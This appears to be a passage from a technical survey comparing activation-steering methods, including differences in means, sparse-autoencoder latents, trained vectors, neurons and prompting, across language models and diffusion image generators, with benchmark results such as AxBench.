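Wong and colleagues compared their vectors with other methods on Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the translation test, the prompt didn't name the target language. The score is the share of outputs in the right language multiplied by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. In the question-answering test, the model read an English passage and had to answer in another language. The score is F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer.

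| Method | Translation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.6 | 13.2 |
| Difference in means of activations | 20.5 | 18.9 |
| Difference in means of latents | 14.2 | 15.6 |
| LangFIR | 21.8 | 19.4 |
| Prompt that names the language | 30.8 | 10.8 |

LangFIR performed slightly better than an ordinary difference in means, even though the latter used parallel translations. LangFIR's main benefit is therefore that it needs less data. Prompting did best on translation by a wide margin but failed on question answering, where the model almost always answered in English despite the instruction.

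Taking the difference over all latents instead of a chosen few did worse on average, mostly because of Llama, where it scored 4.7 on translation against LangFIR's 23.4. Both methods used the same public collection of autoencoders, Llama Scope. Its decoder directions can evidently control language, but including all the latents seems to obscure the useful ones.

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) reports similar trouble with Llama Scope. Its method adds the difference between average latents to each token's latents. At layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, the output was in the intended language only 0.1% of the time.

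They attribute this partly to mostly English training data, and they trained their own autoencoders on 21 languages. These produced the right language 57.0% of the time. Autoencoders trained the same way on English alone reached 60.9%, though with slightly worse translations, so a lack of other languages in the training data can't be the main reason Llama Scope failed. In Gemma 2 9B, training on many languages raised the rate at layer 14 from 52.2% to only 54.4%. The experiments didn't include steering with an ordinary difference in means, so they can't show whether working with latents helped.

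*Strengthening Target-Language Features* also keeps the sign of each latent's difference, so its vectors can contain negative amounts. It adds the vector only at the last token of the prompt.

### Descriptions in words

A list of latents is only as accurate as its labels, and an autoencoder may have no latent for part of a vector. Several tools from 2026 avoid both problems by describing a direction in ordinary text.

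In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model, one to turn an activation into a written description and the other to turn the description back into an activation. Both first learn from Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. Reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The finished pairs explain 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

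The second model can also be used to build a steering vector by editing text. After Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet about a carrot, the description of its activations suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, converted the original and edited descriptions to activations, and subtracted one from the other. Adding the resulting vector at the end of the line changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. *VERS* builds its steering direction in the same way from a single piece of reasoning, then steers without using either model.

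The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included a source that does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements were more reliable when they were about general themes or recurred over several tokens.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee true descriptions either. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* replaced Claude's initial summaries with entirely implausible statements. After training, the reconstructions were nearly as accurate as usual, but 99.3% of the statements in the descriptions were implausible.

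In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) interpret a direction by generating example texts instead of describing it. They trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to take any direction and write text whose activations point that way. The copy's reward is the highest cosine similarity between the direction and the original model's activations on the text. Anyone can check an example by running the original model on it, which isn't possible with a description.

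The researchers tested this on 334 difference-in-means vectors for concepts from AxBench, and on 119 vectors that they trained with Cao and colleagues' two-way method. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read eight texts for each vector and chose the concept from ten options:

| Texts shown to the judge | Difference in means | Trained vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Generated examples | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| Natural language autoencoder | 92.8% | 85.7% |
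| Best matches in 10 million tokens of web text | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Output of the steered model | 85.6% | 86.8% |

A single generated example was enough for the judge to pick the right concept from ten options for 93.7% of the difference-in-means vectors, although the training had included no steering vectors. However, this tests only whether the judge can recognise the concept that the vector was built for, not whether the texts would reveal something unintended. Side effects could easily go unnoticed because the reward favours the single closest match, and eight examples for one latent typically contained only about two distinct texts.

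De Schamphelaere and colleagues also tried the method on 512 latents from a sparse autoencoder. For 89% of them, at least one of eight generated examples activated the latent, and for 31%, an example activated it more strongly than anything in the 10 million tokens of web text. The method failed for 29% of latents that concern lists and tables, but for only 0.1% of those that concern topics. Labels written from the generated examples were too narrow. They picked out 38% of the other passages that activated a latent, compared with 71% for labels written from real text.

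## Both edits in image generators

Both kinds of edit also work on the activations of image generators. The main difference is that an image generator works on the whole picture at once and revises it over many steps, so an edit can target particular parts of the picture and particular steps.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most text-to-image systems are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to pictures and a network learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and repeats three operations, typically a few dozen times:

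1. The network predicts the noise in the current picture.
2. The system removes all the predicted noise, which gives a rough estimate of the finished picture.
3. It puts most of the noise back, a little less than before, and starts again.

A text encoder, a small language model, turns the prompt into one vector per token. The image network has a separate activation for each patch of the picture, and in its cross-attention layers each patch takes in information from the prompt's vectors. Older image networks are U-Nets, which shrink the grid of patches to a coarse one, called the bottleneck, and then enlarge it. Newer ones are often diffusion transformers, which have a residual stream like a language model's. People have edited activations in the text encoder, the cross-attention layers, the bottleneck and the residual stream.

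### Directions in the bottleneck

In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) edited models that generate faces, dogs, churches or bedrooms. They showed that simply shifting a model's noise prediction has little effect on the picture. Each step uses the prediction twice, to estimate the finished picture and to work out which noise to put back, and the two resulting changes almost cancel. They therefore used the edited prediction only for the estimate and kept the original for the noise.

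They made the edit by adding a shift Δh to the bottleneck's activations. A small network computed Δh from the current activations and the step. They trained this network with CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text. The shift had to change the picture in the same way that the text changes from "face" to "smiling face". Training took about 20 minutes on three graphics cards.

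Δh can vary with the picture, so this isn't quite a steering vector. But when Kwon and colleagues optimised a shift for one face without the small network, the same shift made other faces smile too. Applying an equivalent shift to the predicted noise distorted them. Scaling up a bottleneck shift strengthened the change, and adding two shifts combined their effects.

Eighty people compared the results with those of DiffusionCLIP, which finetunes the whole model for each change. They preferred the bottleneck edits 94.9% of the time when the edited faces still resembled the training pictures, 76.8% of the time for churches, and 63.1% of the time when the edits took faces further from the training pictures, such as by giving them a Pixar look.

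### Steering vectors in text-to-image models

Later work returned to the difference in means. In *CASteer*, Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025) generate pictures from pairs of prompts such as "A picture of a man, baroque style" and "A picture of a man". They average the cross-attention outputs over all patches for each prompt type and subtract one average from the other. This gives a separate vector v for every cross-attention layer at every step.

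To remove a concept, they scale v to length one and edit each patch by

h' = h − β·max(0, h·v)·v

With β = 1, this is directional ablation, except that it doesn't change patches whose dot product with v is negative. The dot product largely confines the edit to the patches that depict the concept. For the Snoopy vector, it was high on the patches that became Snoopy, and low everywhere when the model drew Pikachu or a dog instead. *EquiSteer* (2026) adapts these vectors to reduce bias in the people a model draws.

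Other methods steer different parts of the model or use fewer vectors. *SHIFT* (2026) compares prompts such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style", and steers the text encoder and the text activations inside a diffusion transformer. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* groups the denoising steps into a few ranges and uses one vector per range for each block's image or text activations. The vectors are the same for every prompt and image patch, so those fitted at one resolution can also be used at another.

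### Painting with latents

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a U-Net that generates images in one to four denoising steps. For four of its 11 transformer blocks, they encoded what the block adds to the residual stream at each image patch. Each autoencoder had up to 5,120 latents and was trained on activations from 1.5 million prompts.

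To edit a picture, they add a latent's decoder direction d to selected patches:

h'ᵢⱼ = hᵢⱼ + Aᵢⱼ·d

Here i and j are the patch's row and column, and Aᵢⱼ is the strength there. A user of their app can paint a region by hand, which sets A to a chosen strength inside the region and zero outside. This is the short form of a latent edit. An operator can choose which tokens to edit in a language model but usually doesn't know in advance what they will be about, but with an image model the operator can run the model once, mark the dress, and run it again with the same noise.

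The blocks seem to have different roles. Latents from one block mostly affected composition, those from another affected local details, and those from a third affected colour, texture and style. The role of the fourth block, at the bottleneck, remained unclear. This is a little surprising because Kwon and colleagues had successfully edited the bottleneck, though they used other models and trained their shifts to have an effect.

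Many image models, though not SDXL Turbo, have a further complication called classifier-free guidance. At each step the network runs once with the prompt and once without it, and the system exaggerates the difference:

prediction = (without prompt) + w·(with prompt − without prompt)

Suppose an edit shifts the output of any run by δ. Making the edit in both runs leaves the difference between them unchanged, so the final prediction moves by only δ. Editing only the prompted run moves it by wδ. Adding the direction in the prompted run and subtracting it in the other moves it by (2w − 1)δ, which is 17δ at w = 9. Real networks aren't this linear, but Surkov and colleagues found that adding a latent in both runs weakened its effect, and they add and subtract when they edit the larger SDXL. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026), which steers with linear probes, edits only the prompted run.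 A steering strength for an image model therefore means little unless the paper also reports how it handled guidance.

### Removing a concept

Much of the work on latents in image models aims to stop a model from drawing a particular thing. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) trained one autoencoder for styles and another for objects, each on a cross-attention block of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The training data came from all 50 steps.

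To choose latents for a concept, the method computes each latent's share of the total latent activity on pictures with the concept and subtracts its share on pictures without it, separately for every step. The difference is large for only a few latents, and for objects the method selected about two on average.

The edit multiplies a selected latent by γμ, where γ is negative and μ is the latent's average value on pictures that contain the concept. If μ is 2 and the latent is 3 on some patch, γ = −1 changes it to −6. The edit applies only where the latent exceeds its average over a mixed set of pictures, and it keeps the reconstruction error.

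Cywiński and Deja tested this on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects, where image classifiers check what a picture contains:

| Removed concept | No longer recognised | Other concepts of the same kind still recognised | Concepts of the other kind still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A style | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| An object | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |

The method averaged 97.9% on styles, the best of the ten methods compared, and the next best scored 91.2%. On objects it averaged 83.7%, second to SalUn, which finetunes the model and scored 94.3%. Removing an object also damaged the picture's style fairly often. The autoencoders had trained on pictures of exactly these styles and objects, and the method was less accurate on concepts missing from their training data. *SAEmnesia* (2025) also argues that this kind of training can spread one concept over several latents,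 and uses labelled data to prevent it.

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, edit only the text encoder. They encode a short description of the concept, such as "violence, blood", decode the resulting latents without the decoder's bias, and add a multiple of the result to the prompt's activations:

x' = x + λ·W_dec·f(x_C)

where x_C is the activation for the description. A negative λ removes the concept. This is a steering vector built from many latents at once, and nobody has to select or label them. Because the change comes before the image network, the same autoencoder works with any image model that uses the same text encoder. The drawback is that it offers no way to confine the edit to a region.

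Kim and Ghadiyaram's sparse-autoencoder edit reduced the share of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures that contained nudity from 17.8% to 0.36% on a set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. This probably overstates the edit's effect, because they trained the autoencoder on the same prompts and used them to compare layers and strengths. On four sets of adversarial prompts, which are a better test, the average fell from 87.1% to 4.3%. The best competing method that doesn't change the weights averaged 5.8%, and MACE, a finetuning method, reached 1.7%.

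Damage from these edits is often visible, as a distorted face or an object that has changed shape. It is also easy to trace to the edit, because the same prompt and noise without the edit reproduce the original picture for comparison. This is harder in text, where one changed word can change everything after it. Kim and Ghadiyaram showed 22 people pairs of harmless pictures made with and without the nudity edit. The participants preferred the edited picture 44.7% of the time and the original 44.9%. At higher strengths, though, an edit meant to turn a scene to winter also changed the style of a bench. When Surkov and colleagues tried to delete objects, the objects sometimes moved to another part of the picture instead.

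### Early and late steps

Zhang and colleagues, whose work Surkov and colleagues discuss, observed that a diffusion model forms an image's layout first, then its content, and finally its materials and style. An edit made after the layout has formed is unlikely to change it.

Kwon and colleagues therefore edit only the early steps. They stop once the model's estimate of the finished picture is close enough to the original, as measured by LPIPS, which estimates how different two pictures look to people. For larger changes, such as the Pixar look, they edit more steps.

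A direction can still stand for the same concept at different steps. Kwon and colleagues found that the shift for a given change was roughly the same at every step. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) reports that bottleneck activations for different artists stay in separate clusters as the noise increases. Surkov and colleagues trained their autoencoders only on one-step generation, but the autoencoders reconstructed activations well over SDXL's 20 steps. The active latents changed quickly at first and then overlapped heavily from one step to the next.

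Even so, many methods fit a separate edit for each denoising step. Gaintseva and colleagues do this, and so does *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026), which applies both steering vectors and sparse autoencoders to a model that generates audio. One reason may be that the typical length of an activation can change as the noise disappears, which affects how strong the edit needs to be.

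### Comparisons on the same image model

Few studies compare the two edits on one image model, and the closest ones don't use an ordinary steering vector.

Surkov and colleagues ran SDXL Turbo on pairs of prompts such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same phrase with a bunny, starting from the same noise. They then moved latents from the animal in one picture to the animal in the other. For comparison, they moved the complete activations, which they call steering. They used CLIP to measure similarity to the new prompt and LPIPS to measure how much the picture had changed. For the same amount of change, moving latents gave more similarity in eight of nine kinds of edit, all except deleting objects. But moving complete activations was also highly effective, and as the number of latents grew, the latent edit approached it, apart from the reconstruction error. The advantage of latents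 in this test was that they made it possible to move only part of the activation. Since the "steering" used new activations for every picture, the test provides little evidence about a fixed vector.

In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added either one decoder direction or one activation difference to the residual stream of a diffusion transformer, in the same region of the picture. To find a latent for "red dress", they represented each latent by the image patches that activated it most, then compared those patches with the text using SigLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP. Subtracting the text vector for "dress" from the one for "red dress" gave better matches, because without the subtraction the search could return a latent for dresses in general.

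Xu and colleagues computed a new activation difference for each of 1,000 cases, using one picture made with the original prompt and one made with a prompt describing the desired result. Each table cell gives the gain in similarity to the text inside the region, followed by the change outside it, both multiplied by 1,000. The latent column averages results from 15 autoencoders.

| Model | New prompt | Activation difference | One latent |
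|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 37.9 / 393 | 38.8 / 147 | 30.6 / 160 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 36.4 / 290 | 29.0 / 60 | 19.9 / 52 |
| SANA | 39.3 / 421 | 34.8 / 219 | 28.4 / 239 |

Editing a single latent achieved 69–82% of the gain from the activation difference, and up to 86% with the best autoencoder. It disturbed the rest of the picture slightly more than the activation difference did on the two SANA models, and slightly less on Nitro. Rewriting the prompt changed the surroundings far more than either edit. This is a clear disadvantage of prompting for local changes, and one it doesn't have in most tests on text.

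The test favored each method in a different way. The activation difference used a finished example of each result, which a reusable steering vector would not have. The latents were chosen with the same SigLIP 2 model that scored them. Xu and colleagues also picked the best strength for every case after seeing the scores, so the gains are higher than a user could expect from one fixed setting.

Kim and Ghadiyaram's baselines include a fixed-vector method, SDID, which learns one vector per concept and adds it at the bottleneck. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDID left nudity in 3.8% of pictures from the ordinary prompts and 57.1% from the adversarial ones, compared with 0.36% and 4.3% for the latent edit. However, the two methods edit different parts of the model, so the gap may have more to do with where the edit is made than with where its direction comes from.

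Two directions for the same concept can also be nearly orthogonal. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) built vectors for "smile" and "anime" from contrasting texts and compared them with vectors from SAEdit, which uses a sparse autoencoder. The cosine similarities were close to zero, about what unrelated directions would give.

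## Measured comparison on AxBench

In January 2025, Wu and colleagues published AxBench, a benchmark that compares prompting, finetuning, steering vectors and sparse-autoencoder latents on the same language-model tests. Image generators have no direct comparison on this scale. Steering with latents worked less well than steering with a simple difference in means, and both did far worse than prompting. How much we can conclude about sparse autoencoders from these results depends on the details of the tests.

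### Concepts, texts and marks

Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from the labels that a language model had written for latents in Gemma Scope, so each concept came with a latent that should represent it. For the methods that learn from examples, they generated 144 texts per concept, half with the concept and half without. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and edited the 2B model at layers 10 and 20 and the 9B model at layers 20 and 31.

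In a steering test, the model has to follow an ordinary instruction and also bring in a concept that usually has nothing to do with it. Ten instructions at 14 strengths give 140 responses for each concept, method and layer. Half of the instructions served only to choose the strength, a step that prompting doesn't need. For prompting, GPT-4o mini wrote a request to include the concept, which was placed before the instruction.

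GPT-4o mini also judged the responses. It gave each one a mark of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 have a harmonic mean of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any one score is zero, the overall score is zero, as in Louapre's Eiffel Tower tests.

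### The results

AxBench also has a detection test, which measures how well each method tells texts with a concept from texts without it. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen text with the concept gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. These are averages over the four layers:

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
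| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Latent chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Latent chosen with the labelled texts | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

LoRA is a common form of finetuning that trains a low-rank change to the weights. LoReFT instead trains a low-rank edit to the activations that depends on the input. ReFT-r1 uses the same trained vector in both tests.

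The steering scores are low in absolute terms. Because the marks are whole numbers, a response can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. An average of 0.165 therefore means that at least 83% of the responses scored zero. For the difference in means, at least 76% scored zero. Both methods failed most of the time, even at the best strength for each concept.

The difference in means beat the latent on 58.7% of concepts, counting a tie as half a win. Its lead came mostly from the earlier layers and was narrow at the later ones. In the 2B model, it scored 0.297 against the latents' 0.177 at layer 10, and 0.178 against 0.151 at layer 20. In the 9B model, it scored 0.322 against 0.191 at layer 20, and 0.158 against 0.140 at layer 31.

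ReFT-r1 leads the difference in means by more than the difference in means leads the autoencoder latents. All three methods add a multiple of one fixed direction to the activation, so the type of edit can't explain ReFT-r1's lead. Only ReFT-r1 was trained by testing the vector's effect on the output. In these results, that matters more than whether a direction came from an autoencoder.

The comparison with prompting also depends on model size. On the 2B model, prompting and LoReFT both averaged about 0.71, and ReFT-r1 reached 0.633 at layer 10. On the 9B model, prompting rose to about 1.07, while LoReFT rose only to 0.77. A larger model is presumably better at following prompts, and activation edits don't benefit from that in the same way.

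The detection test looks fairly easy, because a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. A method could therefore do well mainly by recognising vocabulary, which makes the 0.695 for latents chosen by label look worse. Probes scored near the top on detection but lowest in the table on steering, so a method's detection score is a poor guide to its steering score.

### Whether the test was fair to autoencoders

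The labels are a weakness of the comparison. If a label is wrong, AxBench tests the latent on a concept it never represented, while the difference in means is computed from texts written to match the label. The mislabelled coffee latent that Ronge and colleagues found would score badly because of its label, even if its direction worked well for the concept it does represent.

Wu and colleagues' second way of choosing latents partly tests this, because it ignores the labels and takes the latent that best separates the 144 texts. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so bad labels probably explain most of the detection gap. Steering didn't improve, going from 0.165 to 0.157. However, both methods choose a latent by which texts activate it, not by its effect on the output. Arad and colleagues later chose latents by that effect and raised steering scores by a factor of two to three, which would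 put latents ahead of the difference in means if the improvement held across the whole benchmark.

The same check partly addresses the complaint about labelled data. The difference in means, the probes and ReFT-r1 all received 144 labelled texts per concept, while a latent chosen by its label received none. When Wu and colleagues used those texts to choose the latent, it steered no better. The choice still lacked evidence about each latent's effects, which the labelled texts don't provide unless someone runs the model with each edit.

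A mismatch between model versions probably did little to lower the latents' scores. Gemma Scope's autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B were trained on the base model, but Wu and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned version. Gemma Scope does include autoencoders for the instruction-tuned 9B model at layers 20 and 31, so the mismatch should affect only the 2B results. If it did much harm, latents should have scored closer to the difference in means on the 9B model. But latents averaged 0.164 on the 2B model and 0.166 on the 9B model, while the difference in means stayed at about 0.24.

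Wu and colleagues also added decoder directions, whereas the Claude experiments had clamped latents. But when they tried clamping, it did worse than adding, unlike in Louapre's test. The two edits differ only on tokens where the latent is already active.

Parts of the design favoured latents. Every concept came from an autoencoder's own list, so each had a latent to choose. A list of concepts that people wanted to steer towards would include some with no latent, like the 40% of London's boroughs missing from the largest autoencoder trained on Claude. Difference in means would need only new examples to steer towards those concepts.

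A more basic limit is that AxBench measures only one use of steering, inserting a topic into an unrelated answer. It doesn't cover removing a behaviour or changing how a model processes code. A prompt is a natural way to insert a topic, but it may be a poor way to suppress something the user is asking for.

### Concepts nobody listed

A difference in means requires someone to think of a concept and then find or write examples of it. An autoencoder produces directions without either step, so it can find ones that researchers didn't know about and couldn't have written contrasting texts for. For example, Templeton and colleagues found a latent for programming errors in Claude without specifying that concept in advance.

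AxBench doesn't measure how well a method finds concepts, because every method starts from a list of them. That list came from autoencoders. Wu and colleagues kept the autoencoder labels but replaced the directions with DiffMean and ReFT-r1 vectors for about 16,000 concepts. That suggests using an autoencoder to find what a model represents and a trained vector to steer it. This approach depends on accurate labels, since training on a wrong label produces a vector that steers effectively toward the wrong concept.

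### One latent with a fading strength

Xie's October 2025 comparison had more mixed results than AxBench. To find a latent for an instruction, Xie listed the latents most active at the last token of prompts with the instruction, then dropped those that were also among the most active without it. For JSON, this removed latents for API requests and for array structures in code, which sounded relevant but didn't help with steering.

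The difference in means still performed best on JSON by a wide margin. It made every answer begin with "fastjson", but putting "fastjson" in the prompt worked less well, so the vector contained more than that word. Putting "JSON" at the end of the prompt also worked better than the best latent, succeeding 67.07% of the time compared with 43.9%.

The result reversed for writing in capitals. The best latent succeeded 81.61% of the time, compared with 65.52% for the difference in means and 70.11% for asking the model in the prompt. The latent's label concerned rules and conditions in user agreements, which often print whole clauses in capitals, and this may be why it worked. Latents and the difference in means did about equally well across ten languages.

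Steering with latents failed when the instruction was to include a particular word. The most active latents were almost the same with and without the instruction, so the selection method couldn't identify a relevant one. Xie suggests that no single latent direction strongly encodes this kind of control. A simpler explanation is that each prompt names a different word, so even a perfect autoencoder might have no latent that all the prompts share.

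These tests check whether a response obeys a format. They don't penalise a bad answer in capitals, as AxBench would.

The fading strength that Xie used on maths problems follows this formula:

α_t = α / (1 + ωt)^k

where t counts tokens from zero. With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 4, the strength is 400 on the first token, 79 on the second, 25 on the third and below 1 by the ninth. The method then typically rescales each edited activation to its original length, so a strong edit mostly turns the activation towards the steering vector. In practice the edit chooses the first word or two and leaves the rest to the model.

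The table shows results for two sets of school maths problems, GSM8K and SVAMP. The figures are the percentages of outputs that contained the right number anywhere:

| Method | GSM8K, 2B | SVAMP, 2B | GSM8K, 9B | SVAMP, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.76 | 39.70 | 22.37 | 64.70 |
| Difference in means | 13.04 | 42.20 | 58.68 | 56.00 |
| The word "If" (2B) or "First" (9B) | 16.38 | 42.30 | 58.15 | 57.40 |
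| One latent | 18.88 | 43.50 | 52.16 | 70.80 |
| The word "Since" (2B) or "to" (9B) | 18.43 | 44.20 | 51.55 | 68.30 |
| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 27.30 | 48.50 | 69.68 | 80.60 |

Across four sets of problems and two models, the latent beat the difference in means in seven of eight cases. The rows with single words suggest that this comparison largely measured the effect of different opening words. The difference in means made the 2B model start with "If" and the 9B model with "First", and adding those words to the prompt gave similar accuracy. "First" worked poorly as an opening on SVAMP. The latents did about as well as adding "Since" and "to", with accuracy within one percentage point in seven of the eight cases.

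Tuning may also have contributed, since the latent's best result used k = 3 on GSM8K and k = 4 on SVAMP. Xie concludes that a trigger word may be enough to activate the model's reasoning without editing its activations. Eight worked examples in the prompt did better than every edit.

### Steering towards a language

A larger comparison on language control went against latents. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, discusses results by Gurgurov and colleagues for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, averaged over 32 languages. Their score is the harmonic mean of two numbers, the share of answers in the right language and a rating of how relevant the answers are:

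| Method | Score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| Difference in means of activations | 84.5 |
| LAPE | 80.1 |
| Prompt in English | 67.7 |
| Prompt in the target language | 67.3 |
| Linear probe | 48.6 |
| Difference in means of latents | 42.3 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 23.6 |
| Principal components | 15.1 |

LAPE is a method for finding neurons that are active mainly for one language. The difference in means of autoencoder latents uses the same kind of contrast as the ordinary difference in means, but it scored half as high.

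*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* warns that these scores compare whole procedures. The loss could come from reconstruction error, a lack of other languages in the autoencoder's training data, or a poor set of latents, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes. The two methods also used different layers, 20 for activations and 25 for latents, which Gurgurov and colleagues chose by testing. Autoencoders existed for only five layers, but layer 20 was one of them, so latents were also available at the layer that suited the ordinary vector.

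Prompting came third here, well behind difference in means, which it beat almost four to one on AxBench. Language is an unusually favourable concept for difference in means. It affects every token, so the contrasting texts differ in it throughout, and steering doesn't require fitting an unrelated topic into an answer. A ranking from one benchmark may not hold for another kind of concept.

### Vectors trained on the output

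Since AxBench, the largest gains for steering vectors have come from better training. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* tested its two-way vectors on AxBench with Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. These vectors did better than vectors trained only to imitate example responses, and substantially narrowed the gap with prompting. The edit still adds just one vector, so the difference in means scored low on AxBench because of how it finds its direction, and its score doesn't show the limit of what a single vector can do.

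Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, also judges that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better than differences in means and harm text quality less. But his experiments suggest that a high steering score doesn't prove that a direction represents a concept. He trained a single direction that steers a model toward any of four tasks, depending only on the steering strength. He also trained two vectors that each steer toward a different task, but whose sum steers toward an unrelated third task.

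Both results conflict with the linear representation hypothesis. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so one could object that a decoder direction or a difference in means is more natural. He sees no reason to think so, points out that an average of many activations is itself an odd object, and asks anyone who relies on naturalness to define it. Neither side has settled this, but either way it makes sense to choose a steering method as he advises, by testing what the edit does at the strength people will use.

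### Neurons as ready-made steering vectors

A third source of directions is already in the model. In many recent language models, an MLP neuron computes its activation from two weighted sums of the MLP's input x:

a = SiLU(g·x) · (u·x)

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, and it acts as a gate that is nearly closed when g·x is strongly negative. The neuron then adds a·w to the residual stream, where w is its fixed output vector. To steer with the neuron, an operator ignores g and u and adds the output vector directly:

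h' = h + s·w

This is the short form of a latent edit, with w in place of a decoder direction. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, so about 459,000 output vectors are available without further training.

Shone and Dunlap tested such vectors in open-weight models in November 2026. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions, and the words that their output vectors promote. The neurons steered about as well as trained methods. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

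One of their examples shows why the choice must account for a neuron's output. A neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds the name "John" when the model recalls either the password cracker John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention John, so someone who searched the descriptions for the name would miss the neuron.

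This neuron's gate opens only when the second factor, u·x, is negative, so the neuron promotes "John" by adding a negative multiple of w. An operator who added a positive multiple would push the model away from the name. Latents whose encoders never return negative values don't have this problem.

A neuron's output vector may also be easier to move between layers than a latent's clamp. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. An operator could therefore use the same vector at different layers and choose the layer based on its effect.

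Like SAE features, neurons supply directions for concepts nobody listed, an advantage AxBench couldn't measure. How useful they are for this depends on how well people can describe them. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run experiments on the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write short descriptions of them. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

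The descriptions were most precise for strong activations, which also had most of the effect on the model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues also found that some neurons have several unrelated roles, so describing a neuron by its most common role can leave out others. This matters less for steering than for reading activations, because steering adds the same vector in every context.

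### Data and cost

The methods differ in what they need and when they need it:

| Method | Once per model | For each new concept |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Nothing | A written request |
| Difference in means | Nothing | Texts with and without the concept, and one run of the model on each |
| Linear probe | Nothing | The same texts, and training of a small classifier |
| Trained vector | Nothing | Example responses or a reward, and training through the model |
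| LoRA | Nothing | The same, with more numbers to train |
| Latent | An autoencoder for each layer, and labels | A search for a latent |
| Neuron | Descriptions of the neurons | A search for a neuron |

All the activation edits also need a search for the right strength. For one method at one layer, AxBench generates 140 responses per concept, or 70,000 in total, and a judge gives each response three scores. For a difference in means, this search can easily take more compute than finding the direction, which requires 144 runs of the model and some subtraction. Prompting avoids the search but makes every input longer. A constant edit adds one vector per token, while a clamp also has to run at least part of the encoder.

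Training an autoencoder takes a lot of compute, but the amount doesn't grow with the number of concepts. Bricken and colleagues used eight billion samples for a one-layer model. AxBench suggests that learning a separate direction for each concept takes less data, even for thousands of concepts. At 144 texts per concept, 16,000 concepts need 2.3 million texts, or 230 million tokens if each text has about 100. That is a small fraction of eight billion. A language model has to write many of those tokens, which takes more compute than reading existing text, but a small research group could still manage the total. Public autoencoders such as Gemma Scope change the comparison because their users don't have to do the training and only need to find the right latent.

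## Why detecting a concept differs from producing it

On AxBench, both linear probes and sparse-autoencoder latents chosen with labelled texts detected concepts well but steered badly. Any direction chosen because it detects a concept can therefore steer badly, even if it doesn't come from a sparse autoencoder.

A detector can use any part of an activation that tends to accompany the concept, but an edit has to change something that later layers use. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first makes the model write about cats, while the second records whether the word "cat" came up earlier and isn't used by any later layer. If the second entry is always 0 or 1 and the first is noisy, a probe will rely almost entirely on the second. The probe will detect cats perfectly, but adding any multiple of its direction to the activation will have almost no effect on what the model writes.

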